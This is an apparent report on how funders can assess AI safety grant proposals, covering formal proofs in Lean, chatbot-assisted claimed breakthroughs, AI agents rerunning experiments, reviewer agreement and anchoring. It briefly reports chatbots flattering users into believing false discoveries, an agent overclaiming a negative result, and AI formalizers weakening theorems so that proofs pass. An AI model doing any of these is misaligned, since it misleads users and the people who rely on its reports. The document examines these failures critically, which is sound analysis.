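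Serious work in this area states its limits in much the same way. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers safety proofs that don't depend on the AI model being aligned. It says that its theorem applies to a formal description of the system, not to the running Python code, and that the description omits timing, hardware behaviour and concurrent processes. The theorem covers only properties expressible in terms of the system's modelled actions and state. An applicant who can state the limits of their own theorem this specifically has probably understood it.

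### What a machine-checked proof settles

The applicant might instead send a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This is real evidence, because if Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. The funder then doesn't need an expert to search 20 pages for an algebra mistake. A reviewer should run the file on an isolated computer and use Lean to list the axioms the proof relies on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a proof is incomplete if it relies on user-defined axioms or contains a marker showing that the author skipped part of it.

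Whether the theorem means what the applicant says is a separate matter. The same page warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" although it is something else. The following invented file has the same problem:

```lean
inductive Action where
  | sendEmail
  | deleteFile

def Harmful (a : Action) : Prop := False

theorem system_is_safe (a : Action) : ¬ Harmful a :=
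  fun h => h
```

Lean accepts this proof that the system never does anything harmful. The second definition says that no action counts as harmful, so the theorem is true but worthless as evidence of safety. In a real proposal, the equivalent line could be many pages in, among definitions that look reasonable. If a language model wrote the file, the applicant may not know the line is there.

People who use AI to translate mathematics into Lean see a statement that compiles but is wrong, empty or trivially true as a central danger. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes the instructions given to its AI system, which call this the "#1 failure mode" and forbid the system to weaken a claim or add assumptions to get a proof through. If the accurate statement is too hard to prove, the system has to leave a visible gap.

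*AIProver* (2026) describes a check that a patient reviewer could also do by hand. The first step is to go through the English statement clause by clause and find the part of the formal statement that expresses each object, assumption, quantifier ("for every", "there exists") and conclusion. The second step is to look for anything in the formal statement that has no counterpart in the English. For the governor, this second step should turn up the assumption that *f* always predicts correctly, which is missing from the phrase "guarantees alignment".

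Automatic tools catch some of these mismatches. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested several on mathematical statements paired with correct and incorrect formal versions. Lean's basic check for well-formed statements caught 41% of the incorrect versions, a language model acting as judge caught 63%, and the paper's own method caught 90% while wrongly flagging 3% of the correct ones. A funder shouldn't count on the 90%, because this is a workshop paper that tests its method on its own benchmark. The basic check's low figure is less surprising, because a statement can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning.

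Even expert mathematicians run into this problem. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the AI company Harmonic, used its tool Aristotle on problem 124 from a well-known list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Within hours Aristotle found a solution and wrote it in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so this version followed from a known result, though nobody had noticed until then. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that hosts the list, confirmed in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that the proof was correct for a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. But the proof settled an easier question than the one people cared about. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom often had to decide what the sensible version of an ambiguous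 Erdős problem was. "Alignment" is much harder to define than a problem about whole numbers, and it has no agreed formal definition.

A faithful theorem can also be about a simplified world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to make sure that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the craft would land. One analysis cited in the essay attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that basing a proof about AI on a world model just moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker also dismisses proofs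 that treat a neural network's numbers as exact, since computers round them.

One commenter thought the essay about limitations was uncharitable, because supporters of formal methods also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. The objection is fair, and funders can use this distinction to tell proposals apart. A reviewer can check a list of pathogens against the ones biologists fear, but has no similar way to check a guarantee that a system is "safe for humanity".

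### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

Some applicants who offer a guarantee of alignment will have arrived at it through long conversations with a chatbot. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a growing number of people who wrongly believe they have made an important discovery this way. The post gives no count, but it lists signs its readers might recognise in themselves. The chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough in a conversation of more than eight exchanges, or with its memory of the user switched on. It may praise the user's brilliance or treat their doubts as further evidence for the idea. The work often combines several fields, invents its own terms and uses words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". The user hasn't published in the area and may be puzzled that experts don't reply.

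These signs are more useful to people checking their own work than to funders screening applicants. An honest beginner with a modest plan would match several of them. The web developer, for example, has never published, works on AI and probably used a language model to write code. A funder that rejected applicants for matching these signs would lose many of the newcomers it hoped to find. According to the post itself, a language model's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea.

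Its tests are more useful because they examine the work. In the first, which takes a few minutes, the author turns off all memory and personalisation and gives a document containing the idea and its evidence to a leading model they have never discussed it with. They use the suggested prompt to request a critical analysis, including whether the project is scientifically valid and novel and whether the mathematics is correct. They don't reveal whose work it is, because models tend to encourage people who present an idea as their own. They also mention that some people do good research with language models while others have been fooled, and ask which applies. The author should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and should not take a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may give reasons to dismiss it.

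The second test is to state a specific, measurable hypothesis, design an experiment that could prove it wrong, register the prediction publicly and run the experiment. The post exempts pure mathematics from this test. The author should ask other people for their views only after completing these steps, with the shortest possible explanation and links to the data and the fresh model's assessment.

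A funder can run the first test itself on a doubtful proposal, ideally with two or three models. One favourable answer means little. In the comments, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Google's Gemini because it flattered people too readily even with this prompt, though that judgement was about 2025 models. Another commenter suggested asking whether there is "prior art" instead of whether an idea is novel, since models call things novel too easily. If a search names an earlier paper, the funder can check it. If the models find a serious error, the funder can send it to the applicant and judge the reply.

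The second test has a parallel in computer security, where AI tools have flooded software projects with poor reports of supposed flaws. GitHub, the code-hosting company, now requires a working demonstration that someone could exploit the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. This moves much of the work of checking from the recipient to the sender. The project behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports instead. Its lead developer said that junk reports stopped being a problem and that the share of reports with real flaws rose above its 2024 level. Funders can't do the same, because money is what they offer, but they can follow GitHub's example and ask for a small working test. They should pay the computing costs of applicants who can't afford them.

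Amateurs sometimes find something real. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that ChatGPT found a way to solve one of Erdős's problems using a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to that type of question. The raw proof was "quite poor", and an expert had to work out what it meant. The amateur, Price, had an important advantage over the applicant who claims to guarantee alignment, because the problem already had a precise statement and experts could agree on whether the answer solved it.

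### What AI agents can check

An agent (an AI system that can run programs and carry out long tasks) can now do much of the practical checking that was once too expensive for a small grant. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, and more for computing. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

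The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier work, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. One agent also wrote a single script that reproduced all its results. In separate work, some of the same researchers found that agents had become far better at reproducing published research over two years. The funder of the $30,000 probe could therefore probably have an agent rerun the applicant's pilot, try it on new prompts and compare it with a simple word count, all for a small part of the grant.

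The agents were much worse at deciding what their experiments had shown. The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent was supposed to design a detector for changes in the data that a certain kind of model receives. It gave up on each of its six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its expert grader called this "a huge leap". A funder who asks an agent to test an unusual idea could get a similar false refutation, supported by tidy code and honestly reported figures. That funder should ask how large the experiment was and whether the agent tried the strongest version of the idea.

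The study also tested AI as a critic. The agents had a separate model as an internal reviewer and three outside reviewing tools, two free and one costing $60 per review. These raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as hand-picked test data and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. But they mixed fatal problems with minor ones and were too lenient. The internal reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts firmly rejected, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the internal reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected anything. A funder can get a helpful list of questions for $60, but still needs a person to decide which ones matter.

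Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Most of the runs used Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, which may do better. In the more recent *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open Erdős problems in Lean, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%). If a proposal depends on a conjecture this difficult, a funder can't expect to settle it with a few hundred dollars of computing.

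### Does checking starve theory?

Demanding a test may favour small, safe projects. Charlie Steiner, commenting on eggsyntax's post, objected that scientists often work without a testable hypothesis, such as when they collect observations, build equipment, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the existing one. Another commenter pointed to Darwin, whose theory explained a huge number of known facts before anyone could test much of it, and to W. Ross Ashby, whose idea of the "black box" became important in several sciences although nobody could strictly falsify it.

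The objection is stronger in AI safety, where some of the most important questions concern systems that don't exist. A funder that pays only for claims it can test this year will get many probes on small models and few theories about what a much more capable system might do. Demanding testable claims can also discourage individuals. The commenter who wrote about Darwin was working on a cross-disciplinary theory with a chatbot's help when the post appeared. They recognised the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". The experts they contacted never replied, and they eventually decided to write the theory up for peer review because reviewers would at least have to read it.

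eggsyntax agreed with much of the criticism but kept the demand for a testable hypothesis, because people who have been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. That is a sensible policy for a public warning. A funder reads proposals one at a time, so it can afford to make exceptions.

A funder can also accept other kinds of checking. A theorist can prove a precise result, work out a small example, or show that one idea explains three published experiments that had needed separate explanations. Steiner suggested asking whether the applicant knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. A reviewer can check both without waiting for a future AI system. These demands would have been reasonable even for Darwin, who supported his theory with years of detailed observations.

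The funder can also pay for initial work on a question that can be answered. The early grant to Timaeus supported work on a speculative theory about how sudden changes during training shape a neural network's internal structure. Richardson admits to being poorly placed to judge whether it would succeed. But the project aimed to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing, and the team had a solid six-month plan. A negative answer would also have been useful. However, the team wasn't unknown, since the main regrantor had mentored its leader.

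Some theoretical work has no useful question that anyone could answer in six months. A funder could still support such work by setting aside a fixed part of its budget and choosing grants mainly on evidence about the applicant. Out of $1 million, it might reserve $100,000 for four grants of $25,000. If each had a 2% chance of producing something worth $2 million, their combined expected value would be $160,000. At 1%, it would be $80,000, which is less than the grants cost. If the funder guesses wrong, the fixed budget limits its loss to $100,000.

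## Expert review and peer feedback

A funder that can't judge a proposal itself or afford to test its claims has to ask someone who knows the subject. In expert review, the funder chooses people for their knowledge and asks them to assess the proposal. Peer feedback comes from other researchers or applicants, often as public comments, and the funder doesn't need to know how much expertise they have. Funders of AI safety research and other unusual projects have organised review and feedback in at least four ways.

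### Asking experts privately

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had $1.5 million to give away in his first grants round and received 656 applications. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, he describes trying to estimate each project's value himself and soon getting stuck. One applicant wanted $60,000 to simulate possible antibiotics, and Alexander didn't know whether the chance of success was 10% or almost nothing, or whether five better laboratories had already tried.

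Alexander therefore asked people he knew for help. Effective altruist organisations lent him experts on global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future. For biology, he assembled a committee of five: a former girlfriend who worked in biotech, two of her friends, a reader who left good comments about biology, and a woman he had once met at a party. They rated the biology proposals and explained their views, and he made the decisions.

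The committee knew things that Alexander could not easily have found out. One member pointed out that a little-known laboratory in Kazakhstan had already investigated an applicant's problem. The members' ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, while Alexander's guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. The biologists were apparently responding to something in the proposals that an intelligent outsider missed, although three of the five came from one circle of friends and may have shared some tastes. But on three proposals, one member gave the highest possible rating and another gave the lowest. Some of these disputes were scientific, but in others one person was excited by what a project would let people do with viruses and another was worried about bioterrorism.

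The biologists had checked one project's cells and methods but not its history, and the committee recommended it. A friend of Alexander's who invested in start-ups noticed that a generous incubator had funded the project a few years earlier, and asked why the team now needed money from a blogger. An impressive executive had also disappeared from the project's recent reports. The simplest explanation was that its backers had lost faith. Alexander added his friend to the review team.

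This design costs little money, but it uses up favours and depends on whom the funder knows. A funder with no contacts in machine learning could pay two specialists for an hour each to read the web developer's $30,000 probe proposal, if it could work out which specialists to ask. For AI safety, Alexander could simply pass proposals on to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had offered to pay for every good one he received.

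### A formal panel

Public research funders usually spread the work across many reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes how the institute chose projects on systemic AI safety, which means protecting the hospitals, banks and other institutions that increasingly depend on AI. Two public funding bodies ran the assessment, in these steps:

1. Over 300 universities, businesses and non-profits applied.
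2. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to a shortlist of 82.
3. A panel of experts, chaired by the chief technology officer of a cyber security company, assessed the shortlist on merit and potential impact.
4. The institute chose 20 projects, which received up to £200,000 each.

The reviewers and panel gave the institute a broad range of knowledge, and no single person could push a favourite project through. The institute doesn't say how many hours this took. If three reviewers spent three hours each on every application, the first round alone would have taken at least 2,700 hours, or 135 hours for each project funded. At $100 an hour, that round would cost $13,500 per grant, which is a small part of a £200,000 grant but nearly half of the web developer's $30,000.

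The web developer could not have entered anyway, because the call was for organisations, and every winning project is backed by at least one.

### One expert with a budget

A Manifund regrantor can decide alone whether to fund a project, subject to Manifund's veto, from a budget that Richardson puts at $50,000 to $400,000. The regrantor finds a project on Manifund's site or invites someone to apply, investigates it as much as seems necessary, and offers an amount.

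According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by the summer of 2026, an average of about $15,000 each. Joel Becker's September 2025 grant of $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering resembles the web developer's request. Another grant provided $502 to help someone travel from China to a conference, an amount that would hardly justify a single outside review.

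Manifund argues that regrantors can also help grantees after funding them, with feedback, introductions and mentoring, while a manager responsible for hundreds of grants is often too busy to do this. Such help would be especially useful to a newcomer working alone.

Regrantors often consult others, which reduces the risk that one expert's blind spot decides a grant. Becker said that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of a young research group in Sydney, to which he gave $150,000. Thomas Larsen asked several people he trusted before giving $40,000 to an unusually speculative project. Seven of the eight best-funded projects in the 2025 programme had money from at least two regrantors. This gives some protection against one person's mistake, but less than it appears to, because a second regrantor can usually read the first one's reasons before deciding.

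### Open public review

In July 2026, grantmaking.ai held a $1 million round and ran most of the process on a website. Applicants published their proposals but could keep sensitive details private, and anyone could comment on or endorse them. Three named reviewers assessed the applications: Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research consultancy Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training programme; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster. Brooks announced that $100,000 of the money would go to the best commenters to give out as grants. This gave people a reason to comment carefully, although Brooks didn't say in the announcement how the winners would be chosen.

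The organisers moved quickly and began recommending grants for payment about four days after the 13 July deadline for priority applications. By 5 August, the account that Manifund keeps for grantmaking.ai showed 18 payments totalling $557,800 and another eight offers worth $239,650. The average across all 26 was about $31,000. The organisers funded at least one career change, with a $33,000 payment to an econometrician moving into work on AI.

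These records don't show how many people applied or whether public comments changed any decision. They suggest that the three reviewers didn't always act as a panel. The payment notes for six grants, totaling $223,000, name only Leech as the recommender, while the note for an offer on DNA synthesis names both Kidd and Abramovitch. All three also give money as Manifund regrantors, so an applicant who failed to impress them in one place would meet some of the same people in the other.

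Each design could fail the web developer in a different way:

| Design | Who decides | Main cost | How it could fail the web developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private questions to experts | The funder | A few hours of favours or fees | The funder doesn't know anyone who has trained a probe |
| Formal panel | The funder, after reviewers and a panel have cut the list | Perhaps 135 reviewer hours per grant | The rules exclude individuals |
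| One expert with a budget | The regrantor, with Manifund's approval | A few hours of one person's time | No regrantor takes an interest |
| Open public review | Three named reviewers | Reviewers' time, $100,000 for commenters and some loss of privacy | An early dismissive comment influences everyone else |

### How far reviewers agree

If two competent reviewers give the same proposal very different scores, the result depends on who reads it. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in medical and academic grants, because their funders keep large records. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for AI safety grants.

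In the best-known experiment, which copied the NIH's review process, 43 scientists reviewed the same set of 25 real applications. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. Part of the problem was how reviewers used the scale. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer scored consistently, but reviewers differed in how many weaknesses it took to lower a score. Two reviewers could find the same three faults in the probe proposal and score it 4 and 7 out of 10.

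All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the scientists had to tell good proposals from slightly better ones, which is harder than judging proposals of more varied quality. But another experiment, with 412 scientists and 48 NIH proposals, half of which had failed to win funding, also found low agreement.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026) is a much larger study, covering 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measured inter-rater reliability, here meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between proposals. For a single reviewer, reliability ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam, a health charity, to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Each application had several reviewers, and the reliability of their average score was 0.50 to 0.65.

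Reliability can be low even when reviewers seem to agree, because reviewers who give almost every proposal a 5 don't help the funder choose between them. On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed from a proposal's average score by only 0.54 points, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust, another of the four funders. Yet a single Kavli review was more reliable (0.26 against 0.18), because Kavli's scores covered a much wider range.

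Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic than among general panel members, the opposite of what they expected. This doesn't show that specialists are worse judges, since they may disagree about things a generalist would miss. For example, one specialist may know that an experiment has already failed elsewhere, while another knows why the new version might work. The funders also didn't assign reviewers at random, so the specialists may have received more difficult proposals.

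Replacing a few harsh or generous reviewers would probably not help much, because stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured forms would help more, though they expect only small improvements. For the probe, a form might define a score of 3 as "the experiment would work but wouldn't show whether the model is lying". Two reviewers who saw that flaw would then be less likely to give different scores for it.

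Reviewers agree more often on which proposals to reject than on which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers using a hypothetical funding line. Pairs agreed about 81–82% of the time on whether to fund the poorer applications, but only 33–35% on the top ones. More expertise made almost no difference. A funder could reasonably give more weight to two reviewers who independently find a serious flaw than to two who both call a project exciting.

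Alexander's biologists agreed unusually well compared with the reviewers in these studies, with a correlation of 0.55. This is probably because he sent them a very mixed set of proposals, some of them obviously weak. Newcomers' applications to an AI safety fund are probably more like the proposals he sent than like the 25 successful NIH applications, so reviewers might agree more about them than the NIH figures suggest.

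### How many reviewers a funder needs

Averaging several independent reviews cancels out some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Here *r* is the reliability of one review, *k* is the number of reviewers, and *R_k* is the reliability of their average score. With *r* = 0.2, which is typical of the studies above, three reviewers give

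$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.2}{1 + 2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.6}{1.4} \approx 0.43$$

The table extends this to larger groups. The third column gives the chance that a proposal in the first group's top half would also be in a second group's top half, if the second group were the same size and reviewed every proposal. These figures are again based on bell curves. The last column is calculated at three hours per review.

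| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Chance that a second group agrees about the top half | Hours per proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 56% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 64% | 9 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 69% | 15 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 75% | 30 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 80% | 48 |

The first few reviewers improve reliability most. Going from one reviewer to three raises it by 0.23 and takes six more hours of work, while going from ten to sixteen raises it by only 0.09 and takes eighteen more hours. Few funders could justify sixteen reviews of a $30,000 proposal.

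Agreement about the top half also overstates how consistent reviewers would be for a selective fund. If two groups of three reviewers each fund the tenth of proposals they rate highest, a proposal that one group picks has only about a 28% chance of being picked by the other. So a rejected applicant with a decent project has good reason to apply elsewhere.

The formula assumes that the reviewers judge independently and are equally good. But a specialist's review may contain a decisive fact, so a funder can do better by finding one person who knows the exact topic than by adding five who don't. The formula also doesn't measure whether the reviewers are right, so sixteen people who all overrate famous universities would produce a very reliable but biased score.

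### Whether high scores predict good research

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with what the scientists later produced. Grants scored one standard deviation worse produced 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents, according to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, so reviewers seemed to notice something about a proposal beyond its author's reputation.

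Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth. This range matters most because the NIH's funding line usually falls within it. In this range, a randomly chosen productive grant had a better score than a randomly chosen unproductive one only about 54% of the time. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the little predictive power the scores had came from the top 2%, with essentially none between 2% and 20%.

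The two results are compatible. Across all the grants, reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but they struggle to rank proposals that are all good. *Research Funding* cites two smaller studies that also found poor predictions, one of more than 400 applications at one NIH institute and one of 1,492 at another.

All of this work covers only grants that received money, so the figures would not show whether reviewers correctly turned down thousands of hopeless proposals. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, especially in AI safety, where a careful negative result could save other researchers months of work but attract few citations. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of the medical evidence), which found "little empirical evidence" on the effects of peer review for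 grants.

A fund that supports newcomers should use reviews mainly to find serious flaws. If a reviewer says that the web developer's training prompts are too artificial, the funder can check that claim. But the funder can learn almost nothing about which of two similar proposals would do better from scores of 7.5 and 7.2.

### Reviewers who are close to the topic

Specialist knowledge can also make a reviewer stricter. Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues tested this in a real competition for medical research grants, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They hid the applicants' identities and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, so a difference in scores couldn't simply reflect specialists receiving worse proposals.

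Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field and to highly novel proposals, and that the pattern didn't fit reviewers protecting their private interests. A specialist probably sees more of the practical problems in a familiar method. Reviewers may not know enough to see how a very new idea could work.

An AI safety funder should therefore be careful when comparing scores from different reviewers. If a researcher who has built deception probes gives the web developer a 5, and an AI governance specialist gives a different technical proposal a 7, the gap may come from how close each reviewer's expertise is to the proposal. The problems the probe researcher identifies are still more useful than the governance specialist's enthusiasm. To compare the two proposals fairly, the funder could ask both reviewers to score both.

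The finding about novelty should worry funders who hope for rare, large successes. An unusual idea that later proves important may look worse to most reviewers than a competent small improvement. But many highly novel proposals are wrong, and the experiment measured scores rather than later results, so it can't show how much good research reviewers miss this way.

### Reviews of theory at Open Philanthropy

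Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found it hard to evaluate the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was an established non-profit, but it worked outside academia on mathematical questions about future AI systems, and few people were qualified to judge whether its work would matter.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to assess a selection of MIRI's papers. After the reviews, it compared the work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also doubted that the research would help much with the risks MIRI cared about. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had been thinking about these risks for a long time and few other groups were doing so.

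In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $3.75 million over three years. One of its main reasons was a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants to other AI safety researchers by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others. Most of its advisers were still sceptical.

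One enthusiastic review thus outweighed those of a generally sceptical group, which can make sense in hits-based giving. The reviewer also had a combination of skills that the earlier reviewers lacked, which was a reason to give the review extra weight.

A funder that copies this approach has to count how many people it asked. Suppose each of eight reviewers has a 10% chance of loving a worthless theory. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them loves it is

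$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

A funder that keeps asking reviewers until it finds an enthusiastic one will usually find one. It would be safer to decide beforehand whose opinion is especially informative and why, then give that person's review extra weight whether it is good or bad.

Open Philanthropy also had a body of papers to send to outside reviewers. An unknown theorist may have only a ten-page plan, which gives reviewers much less to judge.

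### The dispute over academic-style peer review

Critics have long wanted AI safety funders to work more like academic ones, with several independent specialists reviewing each proposal and writing reports the applicant can read. The former head of the Center for AI Policy, who also wants published scoring rubrics, says almost nobody at the main AI safety funders has given out grants in any other field. In his view, they have mostly invented their own methods or learned them from each other. Outside reviewers would have different habits and fewer personal ties to the applicants. They could also help unknown applicants, who have no friends at the fund to speak up for them.

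The funders' most practical objection is the time that reviews take. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund has said that people who are already in the community or have recognisable credentials take much less time to evaluate than people nobody knows. The same manager thought that funding too many insiders would probably harm the field. The objection is strongest when every applicant gets a full review. If the web developer's fund used the three-hour reviews described earlier and funded one application in 20, it would need 180 reviewer hours per grant. If quick screening first cut the pool to five serious candidates per grant, the full reviews would take only 45 hours.

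A second objection is that outside review is slow. Richardson gives the example of Timaeus, which could start months earlier because regrantors funded it first. AI changes so quickly that a six-month wait may make a proposed experiment pointless. But two outside specialists could read a ten-page proposal within a week if the funder had already agreed a fee and a deadline with them. Academic panels are slow partly because they collect hundreds of proposals and discuss them together.

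Funders also say that there aren't enough experts. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this kind of grantmaking, while directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Zvi, who evaluated applications part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent far more than the required hours but still could not seriously investigate all the promising ones.

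A shortage of grantmakers is a reason to use outside reviewers, because a reviewer doesn't have to find applicants, negotiate a budget or decide between causes. Many machine-learning researchers could judge whether a probe experiment makes sense, and the UK AI Security Institute found more than 150 reviewers for its systemic safety grants. Independent reviewers are harder to find for narrow theoretical subjects. If only ten people in the world understand an approach, most of them probably work with the applicant or compete with them.

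The remaining objection is that peer review is conservative, and reviewers in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues did mark down very novel work. Averaging a panel's scores can also hide useful disagreement, as the Long-Term Future Fund's manager feared a common rubric would. But a small group of funders with similar backgrounds can also be conservative, favouring its own ideas. Such a group may need an outside reviewer who thinks a popular AI safety agenda is misguided.

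These objections are good reasons not to copy a full academic panel for a small grant, but they don't justify deciding on a technical claim without asking anyone who could spot an obvious mistake. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, uses a cheaper compromise. According to its *Secure AI Grant*, staff check each proposal for fit and quality and send only the strong ones to technical advisers.

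For the web developer, the funder might reasonably pay for two one-hour reviews at $150 each. One reviewer would need to have trained probes, and the other to know how AI companies test their models. The funder could send both reports to the applicant without the reviewers' names and allow a one-page reply. If a newcomer uses that reply to fix a real mistake in the proposal, the funder also gets useful evidence about how they work.

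### First comments and famous names

Reviewers can influence each other before they form their own opinions. People tend to stay close to the first number or judgement they see, which psychologists call anchoring. On a public site, the first comment can anchor everyone who reads it.

Suppose three reviewers would privately score the probe proposal 4, 6 and 7 out of 10, for an average of 5.7. They post their scores publicly, one after another, and each later reviewer moves their score halfway towards the average of those already posted.

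| Order of reviewers | Scores they post | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harshest first | 4, 5, 5.75 | 4.9 |
| Most generous first | 7, 6.5, 5.4 | 6.3 |
| All private | 4, 6, 7 | 5.7 |

With a funding line of 5.5, the web developer would be funded if the generous reviewer logged in first and rejected if the harsh one did. The public scores are also closer together than the private ones, so the funder might be more confident in a less reliable result. If every reviewer copied the first, three reviews would be only as reliable as one.

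A well-known name can have the same effect. Alexander was astonished when an applicant said that the Harvard geneticist George Church was advising their project, but he then received more projects with Church as an adviser. A member of the biology committee who had worked for Church explained that he was very kind, bad at saying no, and advised a huge number of biology start-ups. Alexander also noticed that applicants used money from one respected donor to attract the next, so donors' endorsements can overlap just as references do. A newcomer with no endorsement then looks weaker than an endorsed applicant, even if nobody has looked closely at either project.

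Group discussion can also produce agreement without making the result more reliable. Carnes and Pier (2017) presented figures from mock NIH panels, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was only 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between the panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The members of each panel had apparently converged on a view that other panels didn't share, and a funder that saw only one panel would have mistaken this for a well-founded consensus.

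Discussion is valuable when one reviewer has a fact the others lack, but it should come after private scoring. Each reviewer first submits a score and a short reason for every criterion without seeing anyone else's. The funder then reveals all of them at once, and the reviewers discuss the largest differences. They may change their scores, but they have to say which fact or argument persuaded them. For example, a reviewer could lower a score after learning that the test prompts overlap with the training prompts, but not just because the others seemed less keen.

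A reader suggested something similar under Brooks's announcement of the grantmaking.ai round, worried that reviewers would anchor on the first comments or on recognisable names. The team replied that it had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other and decided against it for that round, but might do it in future. The change would be easy to make, since the three official reviewers could submit their scores before the site showed them any comments, while the public could still comment from the first day. If the organisers kept the scores from before and after reviewers read the comments, they could also see how often the comments provided new facts and how often they only made the scores more alike.

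## From reviews to a decision

Reviewers may disagree about the $30,000 probe proposal, but the funder must make one decision. AI safety funders combine reviewers' opinions in different ways, so the same opinions can lead one funder to award a grant and another to refuse it.

### Averaging the scores

ARM Fund gives each application to one of its managers, who writes an assessment of the benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold *T*:

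$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n} > T$$

ARM Fund expects to set *T* between 2.5 and 3. Reviewers with other expertise, particularly in charity law, then check the approved grants, almost all of which pass.

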